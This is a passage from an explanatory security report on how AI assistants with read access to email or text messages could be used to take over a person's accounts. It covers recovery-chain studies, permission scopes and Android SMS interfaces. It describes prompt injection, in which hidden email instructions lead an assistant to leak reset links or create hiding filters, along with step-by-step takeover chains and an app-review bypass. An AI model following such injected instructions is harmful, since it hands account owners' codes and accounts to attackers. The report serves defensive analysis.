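The sites responded differently to requests to disable the second factor. Four disabled it without asking questions. Three did so after a waiting period of 3 to 14 days, during which they sent warnings to the registered mailbox. Thirteen required documents such as an identity card or a bank receipt, which the researchers refused to send, and ten denied the request. At ten others, the researchers got in by supplying facts about the account, such as when they had created it or where they usually signed in. A mailbox contains some of those facts, since most services send a welcome message on the day a user joins.

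Two sites for businesses had a less common flaw. Their recovery process relied on an administrator to approve requests from employees who had lost their phones. The researchers were the only user on each account, so they received the approval request in the same mailbox they had used to ask for help and approved it themselves.

For an outsider with an AI assistant's read-only view of a mailbox, 37% is probably too high. The researchers had lost only the second factor and still knew the password, which an outsider would first have to reset. They could also write to the support desk from the registered address. Read-only access does not allow that, although it would expose a confirmation link if the site sent one. Six of the 71 accounts already used email as the second factor. The sample was also far from random, since the researchers picked 16 of the sites for features such as unusual recovery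 procedures. Still, some sites will waive an authenticator app for anyone who seems to control the mailbox, so an emailed request may work at some of the eight sites where access to both inboxes is not otherwise enough.

### Chains, in which one account opens the next

All these counts treat each account separately, but an outsider who gets into one account may find what they need to get into another. For example, a second mailbox receives reset links for other accounts, and a travel site may display a passport number that a payment service accepts as proof of identity.

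An account access graph shows these dependencies. Accounts and credentials are points in the graph, and lines lead from each credential to the accounts it helps to open. The lines meet at an "and" if an account requires several credentials at once, or at an "or" if any one of them is enough. Hammann and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, and Büttner and Gruschka (2024) applied it to the settings of 94 Google users and 91 Apple users.

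The graph also shows how strong an account is. Where an "and" joins credentials, an attacker needs all of them, so the account is as strong as the strongest one. Where an "or" joins them, the attacker can choose the easiest, so the account is only as strong as the weakest. For example, a user might protect her Google account with a password and a hardware security key, and also register a recovery email address. An "and" joins the password and key, so together they rate as high. An "or" joins the recovery address to that pair, which lowers the whole account's rating to that of the recovery address.

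That arrangement is common. Of the 94 Google users, 76 had registered a recovery email address. None of their accounts was rated high, and most were rated low. These ratings are a worst case, because Büttner and Gruschka had no information about the recovery mailboxes and rated them all as low. Google also asks for different things depending on how suspicious a sign-in looks, which a fixed graph cannot represent. Even so, a person who lets an assistant read one mailbox may also expose another, along with everything that the second one opens.

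*SMS Goes Nuclear* (Jin, Ji and colleagues, 2021) examined how access to one account can open others across 201 popular services, many of them Chinese. The researchers' system, ActFort, records what each service requires for signing in or resetting a password, and what personal information the account then displays. It uses this to work out which accounts provide the information needed to enter others. With only the victim's phone number and text messages, an attacker could take over 74.13% of the websites directly. The attacker could also reach 9.83% through one intermediate account and 5.20% through two, or slightly more if several accounts each supplied part of the required information. Only 4.44% resisted every combination. These percentages overlap because a site can have several routes, and some do not correspond to a whole number of sites out of 201, so they are a rough guide.

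Jin and colleagues also carried out some of the chains on their own accounts. PayPal required both a texted code and an emailed code to reset a password. Gmail let them reset the mailbox's password with a texted code alone, and they could then read PayPal's emailed code there. Access to their text messages was therefore enough to reset the PayPal password. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, X ⇐ E∧S and E ⇐ S reduce to X ⇐ S, as before. Here, though, the two rules belong to different companies, and neither could find the weakness by examining only its own procedure.

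All four of the common mail providers that Jin and colleagues examined accepted a texted code by itself. If the woman's provider still does, someone who reads only her texts can get into her email too, so the figures for both inboxes apply, which are 48 of 49 and 25 of 33 instead of 31 and nine. Each provider is worth checking, because the researchers warn that some of the services they tested may have changed.

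In another case, the payment app Alipay accepted a texted code together with the user's citizen identity number. An attacker who could read the user's texts could get that number from the travel site Ctrip, which let them sign in with a texted code and displayed the number on a page of saved traveller details. After sign-in, about 12% of the websites and 41% of the mobile apps showed a citizen identity number, and roughly half of the websites showed the user's real name.

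### A worked example with six accounts

To find the accounts at risk, ActFort first lists what the attacker has at the start. It then opens every account that requires only items on the list, adds whatever those accounts reveal, and repeats until it can open no new accounts.

Suppose the woman has six accounts besides her main mailbox, and an outsider can obtain and use any authentication message that her assistant reads. The second-to-last column shows the round in which the outsider takes over each account if the assistant reads only her email. The last column shows the round if it also reads her texts.

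| Account | What it takes to get in | Email only | Email and texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Link sent to the main mailbox | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Old mailbox | Code sent to the main mailbox | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Social network | Link sent to the main mailbox, then a texted code | Never | Round 1 |
| Travel site | Link sent to the old mailbox | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| Payment service | Code sent to the main mailbox, plus her passport number | Round 3 | Round 3 |
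| Bank | Link sent to the main mailbox, then a code from an authenticator app | Never | Never |

With email only, the outsider opens the shop and the old mailbox in round 1. The travel site still has her old address, because she registered years ago and never updated it, so its reset link goes to the old mailbox and the outsider opens the site in round 2. Her traveller profile there shows her passport number, which the outsider uses with another emailed code to open the payment service in round 3. The outsider opens nothing in round 4, still having no access to her texts or authenticator app. The total is four of the six accounts, while a survey that looked at each account separately would have counted only two as open to email. If the assistant also reads her texts, the outsider can open the social network in round 1 as well, and the total is five.

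The old mailbox is more important than it looks in the table. The woman gave her assistant read-only access, and only to her main mailbox, but after round 1 the outsider has the password to the old one and can send and delete mail there. The later rounds also depend on the old mailbox. If she had removed her main address as its recovery address, email would have opened only the shop, and the old mailbox, the travel site and the payment service would have stayed shut.

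A real chain may be shorter. If she once emailed a copy of her passport to a hotel, the number is already in her main mailbox, and an attacker can take over her payment service account in round 1. Li and colleagues cite research by Egelman and colleagues on sensitive data in email archives, which found credit card numbers in 16% of them and Social Security numbers in 20%. Sign-in through another company's account also exposes more accounts without any further resets. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of their 50 sites let users sign in this way, 14 of them with a Google account. An attacker who took over such an account could sign in to any of those sites where the owner uses it.

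### Whether "every account" is accurate

Taken literally, the claim that an inbox gives control of every recoverable account is false. At the sites that Wang and colleagues tested, access to email alone was not enough to take over 5 of 49 accounts with two-factor authentication off and 27 of 33 with it on. Access to both email and texts was still not enough for one and eight of those accounts, respectively. The claim holds if "recoverable" covers only accounts whose service requires nothing beyond the message, but then it is true by definition and doesn't show how many accounts are at risk.

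How many accounts an inbox opens depends mostly on how many of the owner's accounts have two-factor authentication switched on. Of the 33 sites that offered it, 32 left it optional. Among the Google users whom Büttner and Gruschka surveyed in January 2023, 68% had it on, compared with 6.4% in 2015, but Google had begun to enrol people automatically in 2021. Use is probably lower on other services, many of which do not offer it. Wang and colleagues cite a survey by Gavazzi and colleagues in which only 42.3% of 208 widely used websites offered it, compared with 66% of the more prominent sites in Wang and colleagues' own sample. The higher figures, which are for accounts with a single factor, are therefore likely to apply to more of an ordinary person's accounts than the lower ones.

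Risk checks reduce the number of accounts that an inbox opens. Many large sites compare each sign-in with the owner's habits and ask for more proof if the device or country looks unusual. Wang and colleagues left these checks out because sites deliberately keep them obscure, so a correct code will sometimes fail where their count records a success. In the earlier test by Li and colleagues, few sites had such checks, but 8 of the 14 that did were among the 30 with the most traffic, the kind of site that Wang and colleagues examined. An outsider signing in from abroad might well trigger a check, but an AI agent working in the owner's browser might not, because the sign-in would appear to come from the owner's usual device.

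At prominent sites in late 2024, someone with access to a person's email could enter about nine in ten accounts that had no second factor and fewer than one in five that had one. Someone who also had access to the person's texts could enter nearly all accounts without a second factor and about three quarters of those with one. Using one compromised account to get into another would raise these numbers, as would lenient support desks, and risk checks would lower them, but none of these studies measured by how much.

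The evidence is thinnest for banks, where a takeover could cost the owner most. Li and colleagues tested six financial sites and could not get into any by email alone. Wang and colleagues tested five, chosen partly because a researcher already had an account there, and do not name the sites that had weaknesses. They also assume that an attacker knows the owner's personal data, which matters most for banks because they are the services most likely to ask for it.

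## What read-only mail permissions let an assistant see

A read-only Gmail permission covers the whole mailbox, from a reset link that arrived a minute ago to a passport copy the user sent to a hotel years ago. Neither Google nor Microsoft lists a permission that excludes authentication messages. Some of the best-known assistants request more than read access. ChatGPT, for example, requests a Gmail permission that also covers sending.

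### Four ways into a mailbox

An assistant from an outside company usually reaches a mailbox through the mail provider's application programming interface (API), a set of requests that programs can send to the provider's servers. The API gives the assistant only the access the owner has granted. An assistant can also use IMAP, an older protocol that lets mail programs such as Thunderbird read mail from almost any provider, or work in a browser where the owner is already signed in. Some assistants come from the mail provider itself.

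| Route | What the assistant can read | How soon it sees new mail | How long access lasts | How the owner ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with a scope | Whatever the scope covers, often the whole mailbox | When it next searches, or on arrival if the product watches for new mail | Usually until the owner revokes it | Disconnects the assistant, or removes it in the mail account's settings |
| IMAP | All mail folders | Almost at once if it keeps a connection open | As long as its token or password works | Revokes the token or changes the password |
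| Signed-in browser | Everything the owner sees in webmail, and the account's other pages | When the page shows it | Until the session ends | Signs that browser out |
| Provider's own assistant | Depends on the provider's settings | Potentially at once, since the provider already holds the mail | As long as the feature is on | Turns the feature off |

With an API, how soon an assistant sees a new message depends on the product. Anthropic's assistant Claude retrieves mail only when a user's request requires it, according to the help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*. ChatGPT can be much quicker, because OpenAI lets eligible users create a task that starts when a new message reaches their Gmail account. The assistant in the earlier timeline checked for mail every five minutes, and a task like this would remove most of that wait. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, if the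 task calls for an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews the action.

An access token typically expires after about an hour, but an app can renew it without the owner's involvement if she has given it permission to. Microsoft calls this permission offline_access. Automation Anywhere, which sells automation software, describes it as letting an app see and update the data it has access to even when nobody is using the app. Affinity, whose software syncs its customers' email and calendars, requests it to keep that sync running. ChatGPT also requests it for Outlook.

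To end access, the owner has to disconnect the assistant. Telling ChatGPT to ask for permission more often changes how it uses the connection but leaves the mail provider's grant in place, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Disconnecting doesn't erase what the assistant has already fetched. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that existing chats and saved memories remain until the user deletes them separately. A reset link in an old chat is harmless once it has expired, but backup codes for an authenticator app can work for years.

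IMAP is a poor way to grant read-only access. The protocol lets a program open a folder without changing it, but whether it does so is up to the program. Google offers no read-only IMAP scope. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an app that uses IMAP with Gmail must request full mail access, which includes sending and permanently deleting mail. Google tells developers to request that scope only if their app needs to delete mail immediately and permanently, and otherwise to move to the Gmail API.

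An assistant that works through the owner's browser needs no mail permission scope, because the mail site treats its clicks as hers. It can see her inbox and any account settings the site will show her. Browser access also carries its own security risks. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* mentions a flaw in Claude for Chrome that could have let rogue browser extensions read a user's data.

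Google and Microsoft have built assistants, Gemini and Copilot, into their own mail services. The account owner doesn't have to give an outside company a token to use them, so she may never see the consent screen she would see for ChatGPT, and she controls their access through the provider's settings. *Gemini could be poking through your emails* (Hively, 2026) reports privacy concerns about connecting Gmail to Google Search, although Google says Gemini does not learn directly from the inbox. For account takeover, though, whether the assistant can fetch the current message matters more than whether it trains on the inbox.

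### Gmail scopes and their Microsoft counterparts

The table lists the main Gmail scopes, as Google describes them to developers, and the nearest permissions in Microsoft Graph, the API for Outlook and other Microsoft services. The last column assumes that the secret is in the message body.

| Gmail scope | What it allows | Nearest Graph permission | Can the app read a reset link? |
|---|---|---|---|
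| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Mail.Read | Yes |
| gmail.metadata | View labels and headers, but not the body | Mail.ReadBasic | No |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently at once | Mail.ReadWrite with Mail.Send | Yes |
| Full mail access (mail.google.com) | Read, compose, send and permanently delete | No exact match | Yes |
| gmail.addons.current.message.readonly | View messages while an add-on is running | None | If the owner opens the message with the add-on running |

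The pairs do not match exactly. Gmail's read-only scope includes the mailbox settings, whereas Microsoft has a separate permission for those, MailboxSettings.Read. Every scope in Google's list that lets an app manage drafts also lets it send, so an owner who wants her assistant to write replies for her to check has to trust the assistant's maker to stop it from sending them. With Microsoft, an app can have Mail.ReadWrite, which lets it read, create and change messages, without Mail.Send.

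Microsoft's permissions can also extend beyond the user's own mailbox. *Mail.ReadBasic.Shared*, an entry in an online catalogue of Graph permissions, covers all mail the signed-in user can access, including mail shared by others. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists Mail.Read.Shared among its permissions, and ChatGPT can read supported shared mailboxes. Suppose the woman's employer registers its supplier accounts to a mailbox that five people share. If she connects ChatGPT with that permission, it can read the reset links for those accounts too, whether or not her four colleagues use an assistant.

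A Gmail add-on is a small program that runs beside the message the owner is reading. Its scopes come closest to limiting what an app can see, because they depend on what she is doing. An outsider who requests a password reset while she is asleep gains nothing from the add-on, since it is not running and she has not opened the message. But the add-on also cannot tell her each morning what arrived overnight, which is the main thing she wants from an assistant.

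### No scope leaves out reset links and codes

No Gmail scope in Google's list excludes authentication messages or limits reading to certain senders, one label or mail received after a certain date. An app with gmail.readonly can therefore read the shop's reset email just as it can read a newsletter.

Microsoft names a permission by its resource, such as mail, its operation, such as reading, and sometimes a constraint. Microsoft defines the constraint as how far an app's access extends within the directory, which is its record of an organisation's users and groups. A constraint can widen access from a person's own mail to mail shared with her, but it does not separate password-reset emails from the rest of her inbox. The Outlook permissions that ChatGPT requests do not filter out reset emails either.

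Because the permission has no age limit, the assistant can also read old mail. This includes any identity numbers and backup codes of the kind described in the previous section, and welcome messages from which an outsider could learn where the woman has accounts.

Some products let users choose which messages start a task. ChatGPT users, for example, can limit event-triggered tasks to certain senders or subjects. This filter doesn't reduce the mailbox access the owner granted, so if a message from an approved sender contains hidden instructions, the assistant may still be able to search the rest of the mailbox.

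Google plans a control that comes closer to truly excluding messages. On 24 November 2026 it announced new rules for AI agents that connect to Google Workspace, its suite of mail and office tools. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that administrators and users will eventually be able to stop external agents from retrieving designated emails, files and folders. If people have to designate each email by hand, the control will protect a passport scan but not a password reset link, which an assistant could read before the account owner knows it has arrived. A rule that recognises reset emails on arrival would work better, and owners can already approximate one with filters or a separate mailbox.

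### When an assistant sees only the headers

A header-only permission seems to solve the problem because it hides the body of every message. Headers record details such as an email's sender, recipient, date and subject. The gmail.metadata scope shows headers and labels but not the body. Microsoft's ReadBasic permissions hide the body, preview and attachments. Hiding the preview matters because the first lines of a message often contain the code.

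This does stop the attack on the woman's shop account, because the reset link is in the body of the email. A service would have little reason to put a long web address in the subject, so sign-in links are hidden too.

But one-time codes fit in a subject line, and some services put them there so that users can read them in a phone notification without opening the message. If the shop sent an email with the subject "481920 is your sign-in code", an app with gmail.metadata could read the whole code. Microsoft's permission also exposes the subject. It is unclear how many services put codes there, so a header-only scope is best understood as protecting links, with uncertain protection for codes.

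Headers also let an attacker see which services to target in the trigger step, because the sender names in the woman's mailbox amount to a list of the services where she has accounts. Subjects such as "Your password has changed" show which services she uses now and when she last reset a password. Because senders choose their own subject lines, an attacker can try to put hidden instructions there too.

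For most people, the bigger drawback is that an assistant restricted to headers cannot summarise a message. It could still do useful things, such as sorting mail by sender or listing who is waiting for a reply, but ChatGPT and Claude offer much more.

### What Google checks before an app can read mail

Google divides scopes into three classes: non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted. Restricted scopes give what Google calls "wide access" to user data. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists gmail.readonly, gmail.modify, full mail access and gmail.metadata, so even an app that reads only headers falls in the strictest class. Google classes gmail.send, which only sends mail, as sensitive. Google evidently considers reading a mailbox more dangerous than sending from it, and reading is the greater risk for account recovery.

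An app that requests a restricted scope normally has to pass a review, which Google estimates takes six weeks. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires the app to be of a permitted type and its developer to explain why a narrower scope would not be enough and submit a video showing how the app uses the data. Apps that have not passed show users a warning, and Google caps them at 100 new users over the life of the project.

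Any app that can access restricted data from or through a server also needs a security assessment at least every 12 months. That should include most commercial assistants, since their language models run on company servers. An independent assessor approved by Google tests the app against CASA, a framework from the App Defense Alliance, an industry group. Google says the assessment is meant to confirm that the app can handle data securely and delete it when a user asks. For the most demanding tier, the assessor also inspects the developer's cloud systems. The developer must fix any critical or high-severity findings before the app can pass.

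These checks address the danger of someone breaking into the assistant company's servers and copying its customers' mail. Google's rules also forbid developers to train general AI models on that mail. But an assistant can be hijacked by instructions in an email even if its servers are secure, and Google's description of the assessment does not mention prompt injection. Unless the detailed CASA tests cover it, an assistant could encrypt every message, delete data promptly and pass, yet still follow instructions in a stranger's email to put the woman's reset link in an image address.

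Many assistants need no review, because Google exempts apps used only by the developer and a few acquaintances, apps still in testing, and apps that an organisation builds for its own staff. Someone who sets up an agent on a home computer can click through the warning and give the agent access to the whole mailbox.

Google now argues that a valid token is not enough to show that the user intended a request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google's explanation that the older interfaces were built "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". (OAuth is the standard behind these consent screens and tokens.) From 1 February 2027, Google will require agents to connect to Workspace through new interfaces that check each request against the organisation's policies, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations,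 and work with Google's prompt-injection screening service.

The confirmations cover the ways data leaves the mailbox. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) lists sending mail outside the company, changing who can see a shared file, and bulk edits, but not reading a message. The new rules should therefore make it harder for a hijacked agent to forward a reset link, but they would not stop the agent from fetching the link or passing it on through its own chat window. Business customers and developers have complained that the rules could complicate building agents, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

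### What ChatGPT and Claude ask for

ChatGPT requests a single Gmail scope, gmail.modify. OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese edition of its page on Google data, gives the scope's full name. The scope covers both reading and sending, so a user cannot accept one and refuse the other on Google's consent screen. An organisation's administrators cannot separate them either, because blocking the scope would also remove read access.

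They can, however, switch off individual actions inside ChatGPT. Users may also have a permission setting with up to four levels. The strictest makes ChatGPT ask before reading anything, and the next lets it read freely but makes it ask before changing anything. The other two let it act without asking, one for low-risk actions only and the other for all supported actions.

For Outlook, the permissions are separate. ChatGPT's list includes Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send, and an organisation's administrator can leave out any the organisation does not want to grant. The administrator has to do this in ChatGPT before sending the request, because Microsoft's confirmation screen has no boxes to untick. So a company can give ChatGPT access to its employees' Outlook mail without letting it send any, and Microsoft will enforce that limit.

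In July 2026, Anthropic still described Claude's Gmail connector as read-only and unable to create, send or modify emails. By August, Tom's Guide reported that it could send, reply to and forward them. Google's consent screen for Claude now mentions sending, although Anthropic's help page does not name the scopes. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude's reading tools are set to "Always allow" by default, and the tools that write or delete to "Needs approval". Users can change both settings.

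Auto mode is an exception to the approval requirement. It lets Claude send mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. Anthropic's *Gmail* also lists a tool that creates mail filters. An outsider who got Claude to create the right filter could keep the shop's password-change notice out of the woman's inbox, which would not be possible through a read-only assistant.

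| Assistant and mailbox | Permission it requests | Can the mail provider limit it to reading? | Can it read without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Gmail | gmail.modify | No | Yes, unless set to "Always ask" |
| ChatGPT with Outlook | Several, including Mail.Read and Mail.Send | Yes, if an administrator leaves out the others | Yes, unless set to "Always ask" |
| Claude with Gmail | Includes sending; Anthropic does not name the scopes | Not stated | Yes, by default |

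A limit in the scope still applies if someone steals an access token, but a setting in the product does not. If the token has gmail.modify, the thief can bypass ChatGPT's approval prompts by sending requests to Gmail directly. If it has only gmail.readonly, Gmail refuses to send mail for anyone who holds it. A scope also stays the same until the owner agrees to a wider one, whereas a company can add features to its product at any time, as Anthropic did within weeks.

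Approval prompts protect against the simplest theft, in which a hijacked assistant forwards a reset email. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) lists verification codes among the things an attacker could extract from a connected inbox, and recommends caution about letting Claude send without approval. But a prompt before sending doesn't restrict what Claude reads, so the code is already in the conversation by the time Claude asks to forward the message.

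An owner who wants a read-only connection may have to set it up herself. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, limited his Google project to read-only scopes but got an error unless he granted full permission. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail login also requests gmail.modify and gmail.compose, and recommended creating a custom login that requests only read access. Someone comfortable with developer settings can do this, but most people will not attempt it.

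### A mail token does not control the mail account

Even a token with full mail access does not let an app change the account's password, because none of Google's mail scopes allows it. The closest scope is gmail.settings.sharing, which covers settings such as who else can manage the mail, and Google reserves it for administrators of Workspace organisations. The assistant can read everything the woman receives but cannot lock her out of her mailbox.

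An assistant with only a mail token also cannot use "Sign in with Google", the button that many websites offer in place of a password. When the woman presses it, Google checks that her browser is signed in to her account, then sends the website a confirmation of her identity issued for that website. The assistant has no signed-in browser, and the website would not accept the mail token as confirmation. Google and Microsoft have separate permissions for signing in, which let a person sign in to the app that requests them but do not let the app sign in elsewhere as that person.

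This limit protects accounts only partly, because many websites offer more than one way to sign in. If a site accepts both Google sign-in and a password, it may email a password reset link to the same address, where the assistant can read it. The outsider can then get in without using Google sign-in. Sites differ on whether they send a reset link to someone who has only signed in through Google.

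The mail account may also be recoverable through another mailbox. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT has accepted several Google accounts at once since 28 August 2026, so a user can search her work and personal mail together. If one account is the recovery address for the other, the assistant can read the recovery code Google sends. The assistant's token can't change a password, but an outsider with the code can set a new one on Google's recovery page, though Google may ask for further proof.

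An assistant in a signed-in browser has much broader access. It can press "Sign in with Google" on any website, and the request will come from the woman's usual browser. To change her Google password, it would normally have to enter the current one, which it may not have. Some mail providers still let an assistant connect by IMAP with the mailbox password. Unless the provider also requires a second factor, that assistant can use the password to sign in to the provider's website as the owner and change it there.

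## How software gets to read text messages

Text messages have no counterpart to the Gmail scopes. Other software can normally read a text only if the phone's operating system allows it or if a copy exists somewhere else. An Android app may be able to read texts directly, read the notifications that show them, or read the screen. An iPhone app can do very little of this. But many people sync their texts to a computer, where a desktop agent can sometimes read texts from either kind of phone.

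### Android's SMS permission

Android has two permissions for reading texts. READ_SMS lets an app read the whole inbox at any time, while RECEIVE_SMS lets it read only new messages as they arrive. The user grants them by pressing "Allow" when prompted to let the app send and view SMS messages.

The box in which an app asks for permission to read text messages doesn't mention accounts. For *On the Insecurity of SMS One-Time Password Messages against Local Attackers* (2021), Lei, Nan and colleagues showed the box to 57 people and asked what could happen if they pressed "Allow". Of these, 52 (91%) said the app could read all their messages, but only 22 (39%) said it could get into their WhatsApp or Telegram accounts. Some of the 22 may have been guessing, since more people (58%) wrongly thought the app could leak their location.

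Google prevents most apps in its store, Google Play, from asking for permission to read texts. Under Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, an app may ask only if the user has already made it the phone's default SMS app or default assistant. It must stop using the permission as soon as it is no longer the default, and it may use the texts only for its main purpose. Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers* adds that a default SMS app must be able to send texts, so an app that only reads them doesn't qualify as one. XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon* reports that in January 2019 Google added task-automation apps to its list of exceptions and approved one called Tasker.

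The words "default assistant" are the important part of the rule for AI assistants. If the woman in the earlier examples made an outside company's assistant her phone's default and pressed "Allow", it could read her texts without breaking the policy, provided the company advertises reading texts as a core feature. Her choice of default assistant therefore also determines which app may request access to her one-time codes.

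The policy doesn't bind apps from outside the store. Android 15 requires users to give an additional approval before those apps can obtain commonly abused permissions. Lei and colleagues also found a way past the store's checks. They submitted an app that followed the rules, waited several days for approval, and then published an update that could silently read texts and upload them. Google Play accepted the update within hours. The researchers made sure that the app read and uploaded texts only on their own test phones. Their app had little more than 100 downloads and the test is several years old, so the same method might not work for a popular app today.

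### Interfaces that give an app only its own code

Many apps need to read texts only so that the user doesn't have to type in a code. Google offers narrower interfaces for this. With one of them, SMS Retriever, the service adds an 11-character string to the text message, and Android uses the string to identify the app that should receive it. The string is a shortened hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the app's package name and its developer's signing certificate. The app needs no SMS permission and receives only messages that carry its own string.

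SMS User Consent works without the string. When a text with a code arrives, Android shows the user a prompt that names the app requesting the message, and gives the app that one message if she agrees. An assistant without the SMS permission could get a code this way, but only with her approval each time.

Neither interface lets an assistant running in the background collect codes meant for other apps, at least if services use it correctly. Lei and colleagues tested whether services do so, focusing on local attacks, in which the attacker controls an ordinary-looking app on the victim's phone and wants the codes that other apps receive.

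The researchers gathered 140,586 Android apps, each with more than 50,000 downloads, and used software to search for apps that mistakenly tell their own server which string to put in the text. An attacker can imitate such an app and give the server a malicious app's string instead, and Android will then deliver the text to the malicious app. The researchers examined the 129 candidates by hand and, where they could, changed the string and checked whether the server used the new one.

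Thirty-six apps, with more than 230 million installations combined, failed the test. The researchers' reports led to server fixes that made 16 of them safe by the end of the study. Another 29 apps looked vulnerable, but the researchers could not complete the test on them. The 36 failures are about one in 3,900 of the apps gathered, but most of the others may have shown no sign of the mistake because they did not use these interfaces.

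The messaging app KakaoTalk was one of the 36, and the researchers carried out the whole attack on it:

1. On a second phone, they began to register with KakaoTalk using the victim's number, and altered the app so that it sent the malicious app's string.
2. KakaoTalk's server texted a code to the victim's phone with that string attached.
3. Android passed the text to the malicious app, which sent the code to the second phone over the internet.
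4. The second phone used the code to sign in as the victim.

The trigger, read and redeem steps are the same as in an email takeover. The malicious app needed only internet access, which Android grants without asking the user.

KakaoTalk could fix its server, but another of Android's interfaces was unsafe however carefully a developer used it. This interface gave the app a new random token each time, so the server could not distinguish the legitimate app's token from an attacker's. Google told the researchers that it planned to fix or withdraw the interface, and it now directs developers to SMS Retriever and SMS User Consent.

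People can approve a consent prompt that they should refuse. Lei and colleagues asked 61 people to register on a simulated phone with a made-up app called FunnyChat, which secretly requested a code for their Telegram account. The prompt named FunnyChat although the code was Telegram's, and 35 people (57%) still approved it. Among 51 people who had to type the code themselves, 23 (45%) did. No participant had a real account at stake, which may have made them less careful.

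### Notifications, and what Android 15 hides

An app with notification access can read other apps' notifications, including previews of texts and emails. The user has to turn this access on in Android's settings, and an app can only open the right page. This takes the user more effort than pressing "Allow", but developers used to find it easier to get an app into Google Play with notification access than with the SMS permission. When Lei and colleagues submitted an app that did nothing except ask for notification access, Google Play accepted it without delay, but it rejected their app that requested the SMS permission without following the rules.

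Google's current policy forbids apps from obtaining SMS data by "alternative methods", which seem to include reading notifications. But this is a rule for developers, and does not itself stop an app from reading the data.

An attacker with notification access can also dismiss a notification before the user sees it, according to MITRE's *Access Notifications* (2019), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques. A read-only mail scope would not let an attacker hide an email in this way.

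Android 15 hides one-time passwords in notifications from most apps, a change announced in Google's *I/O 2024* (2024). Android Authority's *Here's how Android 15 protects your two-factor authentication codes from malicious apps* explains that a part of the system examines each notification before other apps receive it. If it finds a code, most apps get only the words "sensitive notification content hidden". The outside apps that can still read the code are the launcher, which provides the home screen, and the companion apps for smartwatches and smart glasses.

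This change also affected legitimate software. In *Add RECEIVE_SENSITIVE_NOTIFICATIONS permission*, a proposed update to an app that connects phones with computers, Redman found that Android has an exemption that would suit such apps but reserves it for preinstalled software.

Users can turn the protection off by disabling the "Enhanced notifications" setting. Some will have a reason to, because apps that answer or forward messages work less well with the protection on. Kosmala, who makes one such app, says in *Sensitive notification content hidden from AutoResponder since Android 15 (fixable)* (2025) that the detection is not completely reliable and tells users that they can get round it.

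The protection may also miss reset links, since Google describes it in terms of one-time passwords. One of the texts that Jin and colleagues intercepted was from Facebook and contained both a six-digit code and a link for resetting a password. Android should recognise the code in that message, but it is unclear whether it would recognise a text that contained only the link.

### The three-hour delay in Android 17

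Hiding notifications does not stop apps that can read the inbox itself, so Android delays their access to certain messages by three hours. During that time, Android does not announce the message to the app, and the app cannot find it by searching the inbox.

The delay first applied mainly to texts in the SMS Retriever format. On Android 17, it also applies to WebOTP messages, which name the website the code is for, according to Google's *Behavior changes* for all apps. The edition for apps that target Android 17 (those built for that version or later) adds ordinary texts that contain a code. The table shows when an app with the SMS permission but no exemption can read each kind of message.

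| Kind of text | Before Android 17 | On Android 17, app targets an older version | On Android 17, app targets Android 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS Retriever format | After 3 hours | After 3 hours | After 3 hours |
| WebOTP format | At once | After 3 hours | After 3 hours |
| Ordinary text with a code | At once | At once | After 3 hours |

NIST allows a texted code to last ten minutes, so it should have expired by the time the app can read the message three hours later. A link that lasts 24 hours would still work for another 21 hours, even if Android delayed the text that carried it.

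As the middle column shows, an app built for an older version of Android still gets ordinary codes immediately. Some apps are also exempt from the delay. Google's developer reference page *Sms* lists those that can read SMS Retriever messages immediately if they hold READ_SMS, including the default SMS app, the default assistant, companion apps for connected devices, and system apps. Google's notes on Android 17 describe the exemptions less precisely but mention "the default SMS assistant app", so the default assistant is probably still exempt.

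On Android 15, an outside company's assistant cannot see codes in notifications, even if it is the default assistant. But if it is the default and the user has also given it the SMS permission, it can apparently read the same codes in the inbox without delay.

### Reading the screen

Android's accessibility services help people with disabilities use a phone, for instance by reading the screen aloud. To do this, an app needs access to what is on the screen and, often, the ability to press buttons. An AI agent with the same access could open the messaging app and read a code much as its user would. The user has to turn the service on in the phone's settings.

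Google Play's policy bars AI agents from using the accessibility interface by prohibiting developers from requesting it for "an app that autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". An agent installed from outside the store can still request it, though Android 15's additional approval may apply. TechNadu's *Android 17 Restricts Accessibility API to Prevent Malware from Requesting Excessive Permissions* describes a stricter block, but it applies only to people who have opted in to Android's Advanced Protection Mode.

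Android also tries to detect misuse after the user has granted access. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announces warnings about apps that forward texts to another number. Malware commonly steals codes this way. A hijacked assistant would be more likely to send a code out through a web address, as in the earlier timeline, and the warning may not cover this.

### iPhones

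In the versions of Apple's iOS that Lei and colleagues examined, up to iOS 12, third-party apps could not read the SMS inbox, and users could not grant them permission to do so. When a text with a code arrived, the iPhone offered the code above the keyboard. One tap entered it in the field the user was filling in, so the app received only the code.

An AI assistant on an iPhone cannot collect texted codes unattended, because the owner must tap the screen for each one. Later versions of iOS may differ in the details.

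A phone's owner can still enter a code in the wrong place. In the FunnyChat experiment, 35 of the 51 people (69%) who used the iPhone's suggestion gave the code to the malicious app, as did 36 of the 51 (71%) who typed it. The suggestion saved typing but did not help people notice which service the code was for.

### Copies of texts on a computer

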